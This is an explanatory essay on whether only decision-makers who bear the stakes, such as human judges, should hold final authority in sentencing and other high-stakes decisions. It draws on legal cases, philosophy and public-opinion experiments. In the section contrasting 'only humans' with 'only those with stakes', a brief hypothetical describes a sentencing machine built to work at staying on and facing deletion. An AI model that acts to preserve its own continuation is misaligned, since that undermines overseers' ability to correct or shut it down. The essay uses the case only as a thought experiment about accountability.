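# Should only decision-makers who bear the stakes hold final authority? Humans and AI in high-stakes decisions

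## What it means to bear the stakes and to hold final authority

Courts, hospitals and border agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate risks, sort files and draft documents. People have argued since at least the 1960s over whether a machine may also make the decision when someone's life or liberty depends on it. Many who say it may not argue that, however well a machine performs, it has nothing at stake. It cannot lose by a bad decision or be punished for one, and it will never be in the defendant's position or be troubled by the consequences. Their opponents reply that testing, oversight and liability can serve every purpose that personal stakes used to serve.

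*AI can recommend; humans must decide*, a letter to the Malaysian newspaper The Star by Ng Kwan Hoong, an emeritus professor of biomedical imaging, gives the popular version of the first view. In Ng's example, a system has analysed thousands of similar cases and recommends withdrawing life support from an unconscious patient. Ng grants that the statistics look sound, but he thinks the decision still needs someone at the bedside who is prepared to accept the consequences. European law takes a similar position on courts. The EU AI Act's *Recital 61* (2024) allows AI to support judges but adds that "final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose but is not binding by itself, and this one gives no reason for the rule.

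### The sentencing case

Suppose a jury has found a man guilty of armed robbery, and the law allows a sentence of two to ten years. After reading the file, the judge leans towards four years. A computer system given the same file recommends six. Suppose also that the system is more accurate than the judge, in that over thousands of past cases its sentences were closer than hers to those a panel of senior judges chose after weeks with each file. Who should make the final decision?

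This assumes a great deal about the machine's performance. Advocates of AI in the courtroom mostly promise consistency, according to The New Indian Express' *Riddles automatons in the court*: a language model does not tire during the day or carry irritation from one case into the next. Tools already in use fall well short of the stipulation. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was right in about 65% of cases, and untrained volunteers on the internet did about as well, according to the Greek commentary *Μπορούν οι αλγόριθμοι να δικάζουν;* ("Can algorithms judge?") in Dnews. Sentencing is also harder to score than prediction, because a later arrest can show that a forecast was wrong but no later event can show that six years was the right sentence. The example therefore needs a panel of judges as its standard. It assumes all this so that we can see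 what remains of the case for the human when performance is not in dispute.

### Final authority

Final authority is the power to make a decision that takes effect without anyone else's approval. In the example, whoever can send the man to prison without another person's signature has final authority. A right of appeal does not change that, because the sentence remains in force unless a higher court intervenes.

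Advising on a decision falls short of holding final authority over it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), as Dnews recounts, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, although the defendant could not examine the proprietary method behind it. The court required written warnings, and the judge still set the sentence.

Drafting a ruling does not amount to final authority either, even when the draft is the whole ruling. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, which a federal court in Nevada decided on 12 August 2026, a litigant alleged that a state judge had relied "wholly" on AI to rule against him. He argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act, so the judge had lost her immunity from suit. The court dismissed the case because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the dispute centred on a case pending before her. Berman (2026), in *Absolute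 Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that she used AI at all. If the allegation were true, the machine would have written every word, but the judge would still have held final authority, because the text had no force until she issued it. Whether she would have decided anything is a separate and less comfortable question. A federal appeals court touched on it in February 2026, after a trial judge told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI as an adjunct to his work. Reason's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that the appeals court repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

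Whether a judge with a veto holds final authority depends on what happens if she does nothing. She holds it if the six-year sentence the system chose cannot start until she approves. If the sentence starts at midnight unless she objects, the system holds final authority and she has the power to interrupt. An organisation could describe both arrangements as having a human in the loop.

Final authority can also mean authority over who makes the decisions. The Asilomar AI Principles, published by the Future of Life Institute in 2017, include the rule that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene said it was unclear to him what would even violate this rule, since people make the machines and so in some sense delegate everything the machines do. He has a point, because if a legislature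 voted to let software pass every criminal sentence in the country, humans would have chosen to delegate even though no human would sentence anyone. The dispute is therefore about who decides each particular case.

### High stakes

A decision is high-stakes if it can take away someone's life or liberty, if nobody can undo it, or if it changes the institution that makes it. Irreversibility comes in degrees. A court can refund a fine. It can release a man after three wrongful years in prison but cannot return the years, and it cannot undo an execution at all. Sentencing one robber to six years barely changes the court, but handing all sentencing to one AI system would change it a great deal, because judges would lose the skill and a later government might find nobody able to take the work back. The EU AI Act (2024) draws a similar line by including systems that assist judicial authorities and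 systems for examining asylum claims on its high-risk list. The duties attached to that list are not yet fully in force because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them.

### Four ways to bear the stakes

"Having something at stake" covers at least four different things, and writers on both sides slide between them.

- *Exposure*: the decider personally gains or loses by the outcome. A captain who picks a route through ice has it, because she will drown along with the passengers.
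- *Answerability*: other people can call on the decider to explain, apologise or repair, and can punish her. A surgeon has it. She goes home healthy however the operation ends, but she may have to account for a death to the family and a medical board.
- *Role-reversibility*: the decider could have been the person whose fate she settles, and that person could have been the decider. A juror has it, as an ordinary citizen who might one day stand trial before other ordinary citizens. Some legal theorists rest their whole case against machine judges on this.
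- *Capacity to be changed*: the outcome can alter the decider through remorse, shame, grief or moral learning. The doctor who turns off the ventilator in Ng's example has it, if the memory stays with her and she approaches the next such patient differently.

The judge is answerable for her rulings but has little exposure to their consequences. She must have no exposure to the case before her, so she would have to stand aside if she owned shares in the business the man robbed. Judicial immunity removes most of the remaining exposure, because litigants cannot sue her for a ruling, even a malicious one, unless she acted in the clear absence of all jurisdiction or outside a judge's role. She is still answerable because the man can appeal, and anyone can file a complaint with a disciplinary body. English law moved from exposure towards answerability. Before litigants had a right of appeal, a loser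 who thought a judgment false could seek to annul it and have the judge fined. Once appeals gave losers another remedy, the common law gradually came to shield judges.

If having "skin in the game" means exposure to a decision's consequences, it cannot be a requirement for judges, because a judge who rules on a case in which they have a personal stake is corrupt. Anyone who would bar AI from judging because it lacks stakes must therefore mean stakes in one of the other senses.

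### "Only humans" and "only those with stakes"

These claims sound like one claim because, so far, the deciders with stakes have all been human. Two invented cases pull them apart.

A human decision-maker may bear the stakes in none of the four senses. An official in a distant capital might approve deportations from a numbered list, with her name on no document and the law shielding her from complaint. As a citizen by birth, she could never be deported herself, and by dinner she has forgotten the files. A machine that passes criminal sentences, on the other hand, might need credit to keep running and be built to work hard at staying on. It would lose credit each time an appeal court overturned one of its sentences, and the operator would delete it for good when the credit ran out. That machine would have something that looks like exposure, even though it is not human.

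A person who cares about stakes should be at least as worried by the official as by the machine. If she would still pick the official, her argument depends on the official being human, and she needs a separate reason why that matters. She has two replies. The first is that an institution can make the official accountable by putting the official's name on the order and opening it to appeal. The second is that losing credit harms only a being for whom things can go badly, and designers can write a penalty into a program without creating such a being.

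A commenter on Masley's blog thinks the second reply doesn't matter. He or she argues that we hold people accountable to change or stop bad behaviour, and that training already does this to an AI. Only punishment that hurts is missing, and the commenter sees no reason to care about that. This argument is persuasive if answerability is only a way to improve conduct, but much less so if the man who wrongly served three years is *owed* an explanation or an apology from whoever sentenced him, since retraining a model gives him neither.

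### What accuracy settles

Some arguments against machine decisions no longer apply once the machine is good enough. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, told Conn that humans need to stay in the loop until systems can show that leaving humans out is more often than not beneficial. The sentencing case stipulates that the system already meets this condition.

Some objections to giving AI final authority are meant to hold however accurate it is. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, accepts AI for managing and summarising material but holds that it should never displace the human role of judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. More generally, the *irreplaceability claim* is that some decisions must stay with humans even if a machine decides them more accurately. The opposing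 *reliability view* is that whoever decides best, under adequate checks, may hold final authority.

The same words can express either kind of argument. For example, some people object that a machine has no compassion. If compassion matters because it helps a judge notice what a less compassionate reader of the file would miss, the objection is about errors, and a system that makes fewer errors answers it. If compassion matters because a man should be sentenced to six years in prison only by someone capable of pitying him, greater accuracy doesn't answer the objection. Arguments from exposure are nearly always of the first kind, since they treat exposure as an incentive to take care, but arguments from answerability can be of either kind.

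### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary rule that we may hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. The manual for an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, so an operator who uses it as specified takes on responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is to blame if the machine departs from the specification. This division of responsibility fails when a machine learns while in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores images of terrain it has crossed, uses them to judge new ground, and drives into a hole. The operator didn't command this, and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the rover's judgment rested on data it gathered after landing. The gap is that no one seems rightly to blame for the harm, because no one foresaw or controlled what the machine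 did. Matthias denies that a high success rate closes the gap, since it doesn't guarantee against the particular error. Yet he does not conclude that such machines must not decide. He thinks society will not give them up, and he asks for new moral and legal practices to deal with the gap. His argument applies less well to a sentencing program that its makers freeze and test before use, because they have more foresight than the rover's programmer had, though they may still be unable to trace why it returned a sentence of six years. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant have since argued that the problem is instead a "vulnerability gap" between people exposed to a system and the system itself, which their blame cannot affect.

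### Weizenbaum and the IBM slide

The irreplaceability claim was made before any machine existed that could test it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences back into questions, and Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. By 1972 he was warning that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, and that people would have no basis left for challenging it. Matthias raised a similar worry three decades later.

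Weizenbaum goes further in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage quoted at length in *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on ELIZA, he concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes get them right, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". When the AI pioneer John McCarthy, in a hostile review, took him to be assuming that machines would stay weak, Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he had said he could see no bound on the intelligence a computer might reach. He objected that a computer does not acquire its knowledge by growing up among people, so its intelligence stays alien to some range of human affairs. This argument is about understanding and hardly depends on the machine having nothing to lose.

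Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, set out the argument in three steps: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe; so it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, disputed the first step, noting that we sometimes want to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. A sentencing judge, too, is supposed to ignore a good deal about a defendant, including his accent and his family's money. Buchanan also observed that, taken to extremes, the argument implies that the worst human decision-maker is preferable to the best possible program.

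His own answer was to have a competent manager who understands the basis for the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. This was sensible for the programs of 1976. But in the sentencing case, the system is more accurate than the judge, so her overrides will make sentences worse on average unless she can identify the system's mistakes.

The best-known statement of the answerability argument is on a page attributed to a 1979 IBM training course. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", and therefore a computer must never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that an image of the page first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet by a user called bumblebike, who gave the 1979 date. The user reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's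 corporate archive searched several times and found no copy. The page may still be genuine, because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived, but the only evidence for its date and setting is that user's account.

The slide's argument leaves out a premise, that whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. Without that premise, a computer's inability to answer for a decision doesn't imply that it must not make one. Companies routinely separate the two roles, and a manager who hands a decision to a machine can still be blamed. Matthias offers the best defense of the slide by arguing that the manager may not have known or controlled enough for the blame to be fair.

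## The view that those who judge must be open to judgment themselves

The argument on the IBM slide is about somebody having to answer for a decision after it goes wrong. The American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make an argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that applies even when nothing goes wrong. They argue that democratic judgment requires role-reversibility, so the people who pass judgment must be open to judgment themselves.

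Brennan-Marquez and Henderson wanted a defense of human judges that would still hold as the technology improved. The usual defense is that people use intuition and experience to catch errors, some of them disastrous, that a machine would miss. They find this plausible for now but expect it to weaken, so they give up this defense at the start of their own argument.

### The argument

1. Suppose machines become more accurate and more consistent than human judges.
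2. In a democracy, judgment is something a community does to itself.
3. A community judges itself only if the judge could have stood where the defendant stands, and the defendant where the judge stands.
4. A machine cannot stand where the defendant stands. Nobody can try it for armed robbery or send it to prison for six years.
5. So when a machine passes sentence, the community is not judging itself, and that is a reason to keep a human judge even though the machine is more accurate.

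Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar who reviewed the article approvingly for Jotwell in 2019, quotes its explanation of step 2. According to that explanation, the judge should be able to tell the defendant that *we* imposed these limits on ourselves, and that someone else happens to have to answer to them this time. The defendant should be able to say that *we* run this process ourselves, and that someone else happens to be running it this time.

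So the community has to apply the law as well as make it. In the sentencing case, an elected legislature set the range of two to ten years for armed robbery, and its members would face the same range if they committed the same crime. That would still be true if a machine chose the sentence, but then nobody who could have been in the man's position would be applying the law to him.

Pasquale contrasts this kind of self-rule with authoritarian legal systems, which place the authorities above the citizens they judge. Suppose a queen's law also punishes armed robbery with two to ten years, and she too sentences the man to six. He serves the same time for the same crime, so if something is wrong with her judgment, it can't be the length of the sentence. But she stands above the law she applies, and he could never have sat on the throne.

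The contrast supports Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument less than it seems to. A queen who is exempt from her own law can use it to jail her rivals, or make it harsher than she would ever accept for herself. That is much of why people object to monarchs, but a sentencing program has no rivals to jail. A closer comparison would be a queen who has no interests of her own, cannot change the law, and loses her throne whenever her subjects vote her out. It is much less obvious why she shouldn't pass sentence. The company that runs the program does have interests, however. If its staff could quietly change how the program treats certain defendants, the man would face something close to a monarch. Pasquale imagines a defendant asking who programmed the judge and what they were paid.

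Step 3 also seems to rule out judging ourselves through an instrument. Suppose a town council votes to install cameras that fine speeding drivers automatically. The cameras can't be fined, but the councillors drive on the same roads and the voters can have the cameras removed. Most people would probably say that the town is governing itself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that a fine is not a prison sentence, or that reading a speed takes no judgment. Both answers are reasonable, but they mean that self-rule doesn't always require role-reversibility, so the argument needs a further premise about why serious punishment in particular has to come from a fellow citizen.

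### The jury

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury, whose members serve for one trial and go home. The defendant could have been called for jury duty just as they were. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this possibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though they don't claim it is why juries came into existence, at least not in any strong sense.

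As Pasquale reports Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument, jurors respond to the act of judging as humans rather than as officials, and this helps the legal system recognise the burden that judgment places on people. The argument doesn't rely on jurors being wiser than officials, and it applies even when a professional judge would have reached the same verdict. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson describe the jurors' attitude as "there but for the grace of god". A juror at her first trial may well think this about a robber, while a judge who has sentenced four hundred robbers may have stopped thinking it.

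The jury is a good example for this view but fits the sentencing case poorly, because in most American criminal trials the jury decides guilt and a judge then chooses the sentence. The man in our example has already been judged by his fellow citizens before anyone chooses between four years and six. A defender of AI sentencing could say that the jury has already satisfied the principle and that a professional judge adds little. Someone who holds the view would have to reply that choosing a sentence is as much an act of judgment as reaching a verdict. This is plausible, since sentencing someone to six years is very different from sentencing them to two, but it means the argument has to hold for professional judges, not only for juries.

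Juries don't fully meet the principle either. A foreign resident can stand trial before an American jury but cannot sit on one. Many states also bar people with felony convictions from serving, so someone convicted of robbery may be excluded for life.

### How reversible the roles have to be

Many judges have the education and financial security that make them very unlikely ever to face some of the charges they try, such as robbery. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato, who observed in 1977 that members of the public to some degree believe judges cannot free themselves from their "relatively privileged class position". He thought computers might therefore look more impartial to them.

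Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require "a meaningful sense" in which the roles could always be inverted. A lot depends on what counts as meaningful.

On a demanding reading of role-reversibility, a judge must run a real risk of being tried on a similar charge. Few professional judges meet that standard for street crime. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could treat this as a reason to reform the courts, perhaps by letting juries choose sentences. But as long as human judges have very little role-reversibility, replacing them with better machines would sacrifice very little of it, and the case for doing so looks hard to resist.

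On a lenient reading, the judge only has to be subject to the same law as the defendant. She would face the same charge if she did the same thing, however unlikely that is. This reading supports the view best, because it allows the human judge and rules out both the machine and the queen, who was above the law. But the law doesn't apply to a sentencing program for the same reason it doesn't apply to the courtroom clock, and it's unclear why a defendant should resent that as he might resent a queen's privilege.

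Even the lenient reading excludes some human deciders, such as the official who approves deportations from a numbered list. She is a citizen by birth, so her country could not deport her, just as it could not deport a machine. One could stretch the reading to include her and still exclude the machine by saying that she might have been born elsewhere. But then all she shares with the people on her list is that they are human and that their birthplaces were a matter of luck. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can't appeal to her humanity, because they hold that being human does not matter in itself.

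On this view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants. But a legislature could pass a statute next week that makes sentencing programs liable to prosecution. The program would then be subject to the law, and a robber it sentenced would be no better off. To rule this out, the view must also require that punishment matter to the machine in something like the way prison matters to the robber.

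Pasquale holds a version of this view, objecting that a robot judge cannot experience punishment as a human would and that any remorse it displayed would be simulated. He also repeats a warning from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that companies could use robots with legal personality as "liability shields". His version is harder to satisfy by passing a law, but it shifts the argument from role-reversibility, which concerns the judge's position in relation to the defendant, to what the judge can feel. It also gives engineers a reason to build machines with something to lose.

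### Serving the same ends another way

Children sharing a cake sometimes use the rule that one cuts and the other chooses. The rule makes the cutter careful, because she may get the smaller piece. If a machine could cut the cake into equal halves to the gram, nobody would need the rule, and it would be odd to object that the machine doesn't risk getting the smaller piece.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a reply of this kind in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He calls role-reversibility a formal ideal, meaning that it concerns how the roles are arranged. He thinks we value this arrangement for the sake of substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. Role-reversibility could therefore be necessary for democratic government when humans judge but not when machines do. More generally, he argues that disruptive technologies can make it possible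 to achieve one ideal without another that has always accompanied it, so we have to examine each separately.

Whether this works depends on what the ends are. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's own case for role-reversibility suggests some candidates.

One argument for this view is that it encourages restraint, since people who might face a law themselves have a reason not to make it cruel. AI sentencing mostly preserves this restraint, because the legislators who set the sentencing range still live under it, and anyone can compare the program's sentences with those of a panel of senior judges.

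Another argument for role-reversibility is that it makes deciders take the process seriously and respect its gravity for the people affected. If seriousness means reading the whole file and weighing every point in it, a machine can do this for every defendant, including the last one of the week, and testing can show whether it does.

It is harder to see how a machine could help a community recognise the harm its punishments do. When a jury convicts someone, twelve people know they took part in the decision, but if a program sentences ten thousand people a year, there may be no one who knows that about themselves. A legislature could require randomly chosen citizens to watch the hearings and visit the prisons. They would learn what the sentences do to people, perhaps better than most jurors do, but they would not have sent anyone to prison themselves.

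Another claim is that the man should answer to an equal. No substitute could achieve this, because answering to an equal means being judged by someone who is open to the same judgment. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it does nothing for accuracy, and someone who believes this has no reason to accept a replacement. But calling a value intrinsic isn't an argument for it, and feeling that a replacement is unfair doesn't show that it is. A child who had grown up with the cake-cutting rule might feel that a cake cut by machine was unfair, and she would be wrong. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply is strongest on restraint and seriousness, and weakest on equality.

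One can reject role-reversibility and still oppose AI judges, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) does in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He argues that a valid decision has to rest on the right reasons. Even if a system accurately predicted how a good human judge would decide, he says, its prediction would rest on correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts, which are not the right reasons for a decision.

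### Mercy

The same journal published a further defense of role-reversibility alongside Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. They place the argument in a tradition of thought about criminal justice that runs from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca.

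Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved, and legal rules cannot fully explain mercy.

This is why a machine might be unable to show mercy. Suppose the designers of the sentencing program tell it to take two years off whenever the defendant has small children. Every such defendant is then entitled to the reduction and can appeal if he doesn't get it, so it is no longer mercy. If the program instead took two years off one sentence in twenty at random, nobody would be entitled to the reduction, but nobody would call it mercy either. The lottery lacks a judge who could rightly insist on the full sentence but relents because of something she sees in the defendant. A judge who thinks she might have ended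 up in his place has a reason to relent.

But a judge can show mercy without thinking that she could be judged herself. Seneca addressed his essay *On Mercy* to the emperor Nero, who was in no danger of standing trial before his subjects, and kings above the law have pardoned people for centuries. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez claim only that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, which is consistent with these examples. An argument from mercy would therefore still allow a queen to judge subjects who could not judge her.

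The claim about automation is also open to doubt. A program trained on thousands of past sentencing decisions doesn't follow a written list of conditions. It could pick up the leniency of the judges it learned from, and perhaps nobody could state the rule it was following. If mercy is leniency that no legal rule fully explains, the program's leniency might count as mercy. The authors could answer that mercy depends on what goes on in the judge and that the program only copies its results. Without that answer, the "in principle" claim has little support. The summary of the 2026 lecture is more cautious and describes mercy as "far harder to automate". However, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expected technology to overcome that kind of difficulty.

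Even if they are right that only a human can show mercy, that wouldn't give a human final authority over sentences. The program could set the man's sentence at six years, effective automatically, and the judge could be allowed to lower it but not raise it. Presidents and governors already have a similar power to grant pardons. The program would have final authority over the maximum sentence, and a human would decide whether to show mercy. This would make sentencing less fair, because people tend to relent more easily for those who remind them of themselves. A judge might reduce the sentence of a robber who reminds her of her son, but not the sentence of the next robber.

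### What people think of AI judges

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument concerns what a democracy owes defendants. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments in the United States on a separate question, whether ordinary people feel wronged by a machine judge.

In September 2020 the researchers gave each of 1,710 adults one short story about a man called John Smith. In some versions he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, in others he wanted bail on a marijuana charge, and in the rest he was awaiting sentence for manslaughter because a bank teller had died of a heart attack during his robbery. He lost in every version. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. When an algorithm decided and John got a hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to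 assess. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower on average than the human judge. A hearing raised the rating by about 0.30, as did a decision that people could follow. The gap between human and algorithm was not significantly larger for a prison sentence than for a camera. The type of case affected ratings more than the type of judge did. Chen and colleagues' estimates put the rating at about 4.4 for an algorithm that gave John the maximum of fifteen years, and about 3.6 for a human arbitrator who refused him a refund. They tentatively offer one possible explanation, that people distrust private arbitration.

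A second experiment, in March 2021, gave 5,086 participants only the bail story. This time the gap was 0.58. A hearing added 0.29 and an understandable decision added 0.30, and neither helped human judges detectably more than it helped the algorithm. Together they about equaled the gap, so an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision scored about the same as a human who did neither.

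Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", and it could matter for small claims and benefits disputes, where a human hearing is often too expensive. It offers less to the robber, who already gets a hearing from the human judge. A machine that also gave him one would only match the judge in that respect, and participants still preferred the human when both offered the same procedure.

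The researchers also tried to explain the gap. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, the belief that a human would understand John's perspective better for 12%, and the sense that he had a chance to speak for 2%. These figures depend on a strong assumption that, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can verify. The stories described the human and the algorithm as equally accurate in nearly the same words, but many participants evidently didn't believe it. If better evidence changed their minds, a good part of the gap might close.

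The four factors together leave about 30% of the gap unexplained. Some of the remainder could reflect a feeling that John should answer to someone who might have been in his place, and some could reflect unfamiliarity with AI judges. These explanations can't be separated using the experiments, which included no question about role-reversibility.

Asking people about the principle would not have settled it either. People may find a popular queen's justice fair, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would still say that her subjects are not governing themselves. Chen and colleagues accept that people can believe a procedure is fair when it isn't, and they warn that designers could exploit this with long hearings that never change the result or with soothing but untrue explanations. Public opinion matters in another way, because people obey the law partly because they think it fair, and a court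 that most people distrust will have trouble enforcing its rulings. That is a practical reason to keep human judges, but only until people trust the machines to be accurate, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson granted that accuracy from the start.

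## The view that those who decide must be able to be changed by the outcome

In September 2003 the leaders of Hamas met in a three-storey apartment building in Gaza, and Israeli intelligence officials wanted to drop a bomb large enough to bring it down. Moshe Yaalon, the army's chief of staff, opposed the plan. According to an essay on autonomous weapons in the Jewish journal Sapir, he was troubled by an earlier strike on a Hamas leader that had also killed more than a dozen non-combatants. He told the Washington Post that he had to be able to look at himself in the mirror after any action. The prime minister took his advice and approved a smaller missile, which hit the third floor, but the Hamas leaders were meeting on the first floor and fled.

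The essay doesn't settle whether Yaalon was right, and the head of the security service thought the larger bomb proportionate. But it argues that giving such decisions to an autonomous drone system, even one as reliable as human commanders, would be a terrible mistake, because no one would go through a moral reckoning like Yaalon's. On this view, a decider must be able to be changed by the outcome. This differs from role-reversibility, since a juror who forgets the trial within a week hasn't been changed by it but could still stand trial herself one day.

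Two arguments for the view are easy to confuse. The first is that a person who can feel the harm she has done can become a better decider, and a machine can't. The second is that the decider owes something to the person whose fate she settles. Suppose the judge gives the robber six years, and six years is right. She has no mistake to regret or learn from, so the first argument is no reason to prefer her to a machine in this case, but the second still applies.

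### Whom blame can reach

Matthias thought that nobody can rightly be blamed for what a learning machine does, because nobody knew or controlled enough. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, reply that this can't be what sets machines apart, because people don't know or control much of what they do either. They cite experiments in which national flags led people to vote for more central parties and disgusting faces changed people's moral ratings, though they note that researchers still dispute how well such findings replicate. Their argument would also work with the more familiar observation that people often don't know why they acted and make up a reason when asked. The judge who leans towards four years may have no idea why she doesn't lean towards five.

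If ignorance and weak control removed responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. People still blame one another, and Vallor and Vierkant ask what justifies it. They start with P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that a theory of responsibility should begin with the reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment, indignation and gratitude that people have in response to how others treat them. They take from Victoria McGeer the idea that responding to moral reasons is a skill, which people acquire and keep up only with the help of other people's reactions. Being responsible is therefore more like a skill such as mountain biking than a fixed condition such as lactose intolerance. Manuel Vargas adds that the purpose of holding people responsible is to build better beings. On this theory, blame is justified because it tends to make people more alert to what they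 do to others, even when they couldn't have foreseen the harm this time.

This kind of blame works because it hurts a little. A man who learns that he injured someone feels ashamed and fears that others will shun him, so he takes more care. Blame can't work this way on a machine that feels no shame and doesn't fear exclusion. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

The people who build and run the machine can feel anger, and Vallor and Vierkant agree that blame should go to them but doubt that it will reach them. Dozens of people in several organisations may each have contributed a little, and those organisations separate them from the person who got hurt.

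Vallor and Vierkant compare two medical errors. In the first, a clinician makes a wrong diagnosis, leaving her patient permanently disabled. Even in hindsight, the clinician can't say why she read the symptoms as she did. Everyone still knows she must answer for the mistake, and the patient's sense of betrayal may make her more careful or lead her to check her guesses with a colleague. In the second, a patient uploads lab results and an automated system returns the wrong diagnosis, with the same consequence. A medical professional occasionally checks samples of the system's output but never meets patients. This patient doesn't know whom to be angry with. The checker has no clearer duty to come forward than the data scientist or the model builder, and none of them promised to care for the patient.

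Vallor and Vierkant then change the automated case so that the medical professional also invented and built the system and is the only one who deploys it. He may understand the error no better than the checker did, but he is clearly the person who must face the patient. They conclude that the trouble in the original case came from many people being involved, since the machine is just as opaque in both cases.

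This supports their account of the problem but weakens the case for human final authority. The inventor's machine still issues each diagnosis without anyone's approval. If his answering for it is enough, a hospital could let its own system decide and appoint a doctor to answer for it. Vallor and Vierkant don't deny this. They say that corporations and bureaucracies have long had vulnerability gaps. The official who approves deportations from a numbered list, for example, is as well protected from the people on it as any software engineer. Vallor and Vierkant expect the remedies for AI to resemble the remedies for these older gaps.

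The appointment would have to carry real power, though, such as the power to withdraw the system. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who faces stranded passengers while an automated system decides how to rebook them. She can feel their anger, but she learns nothing from it because she didn't cause the problem and can't fix it. A doctor whose only job was to receive complaints would be in the same position, a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs blame for the system.

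Vallor and Vierkant also suspect that tools dull the feelings that blame relies on. They write that an artist who would blush if caught stealing from a colleague finds it harder to feel ashamed when an image generator did the stealing. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from online conversations they have seen, but a judge who hands down a sentence generated by a program could easily feel the same way.

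Human judges may not learn much from remorse, because they seldom hear about the bad results of their decisions. Unlike a clinician, who often sees her patients again, a judge may never again see a robber she sentenced. She may be capable of remorse but have little occasion for it during her career.

### Whether good behaviour is enough

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, also begins with Strawson but reaches a very different conclusion. She thinks blame directly trains behaviour. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of the match. His friend's resentment stings, so next time he keeps his promise. Breaking the promise was wrong whether or not anyone resented it, but the resentment also gives him a selfish reason to behave, and nobody can tell afterwards whether he acted for that reason or because breaking promises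 is wrong. Gogoshin argues that if our practices can detect and enforce only reliable good behaviour, then the capacity for it is what makes someone a responsible agent. A robot that reliably followed moral norms would therefore count as one.

Vallor and Vierkant answer that blame aims at better agents as well as better behaviour. A responsible person understands why a norm matters and keeps adjusting to what other people tell her. A machine trained to follow the norm understands nothing about it, so any improvement in its conduct comes from the understanding of the people who design and regulate it. Vallor and Vierkant borrow the philosopher Per-Erik Milam's comparison to an asteroid, which we don't consider a responsible agent just because we can steer it away from the Earth.

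They seem right about asteroids, and probably about the word "responsible" too, but it is less clear that this bears on who should decide. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system wants correct diagnoses for its patients, and it doesn't have to settle whether the system deserves credit. Understanding would matter if it helped in cases unlike the training data, where a person might see the point of a rule and a machine might not. That worry is serious, but it is about errors, and the sentencing case assumes that the machine makes fewer of them.

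In a later paper, *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) doubts that blame does people much good either, and takes two examples from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to punish workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small faults until they became big ones. The company then stopped blaming individuals and treated every reported fault as useful information, and it became known for cars with few defects. Air traffic controllers' error rate also fell dramatically after their managers made a similar change.

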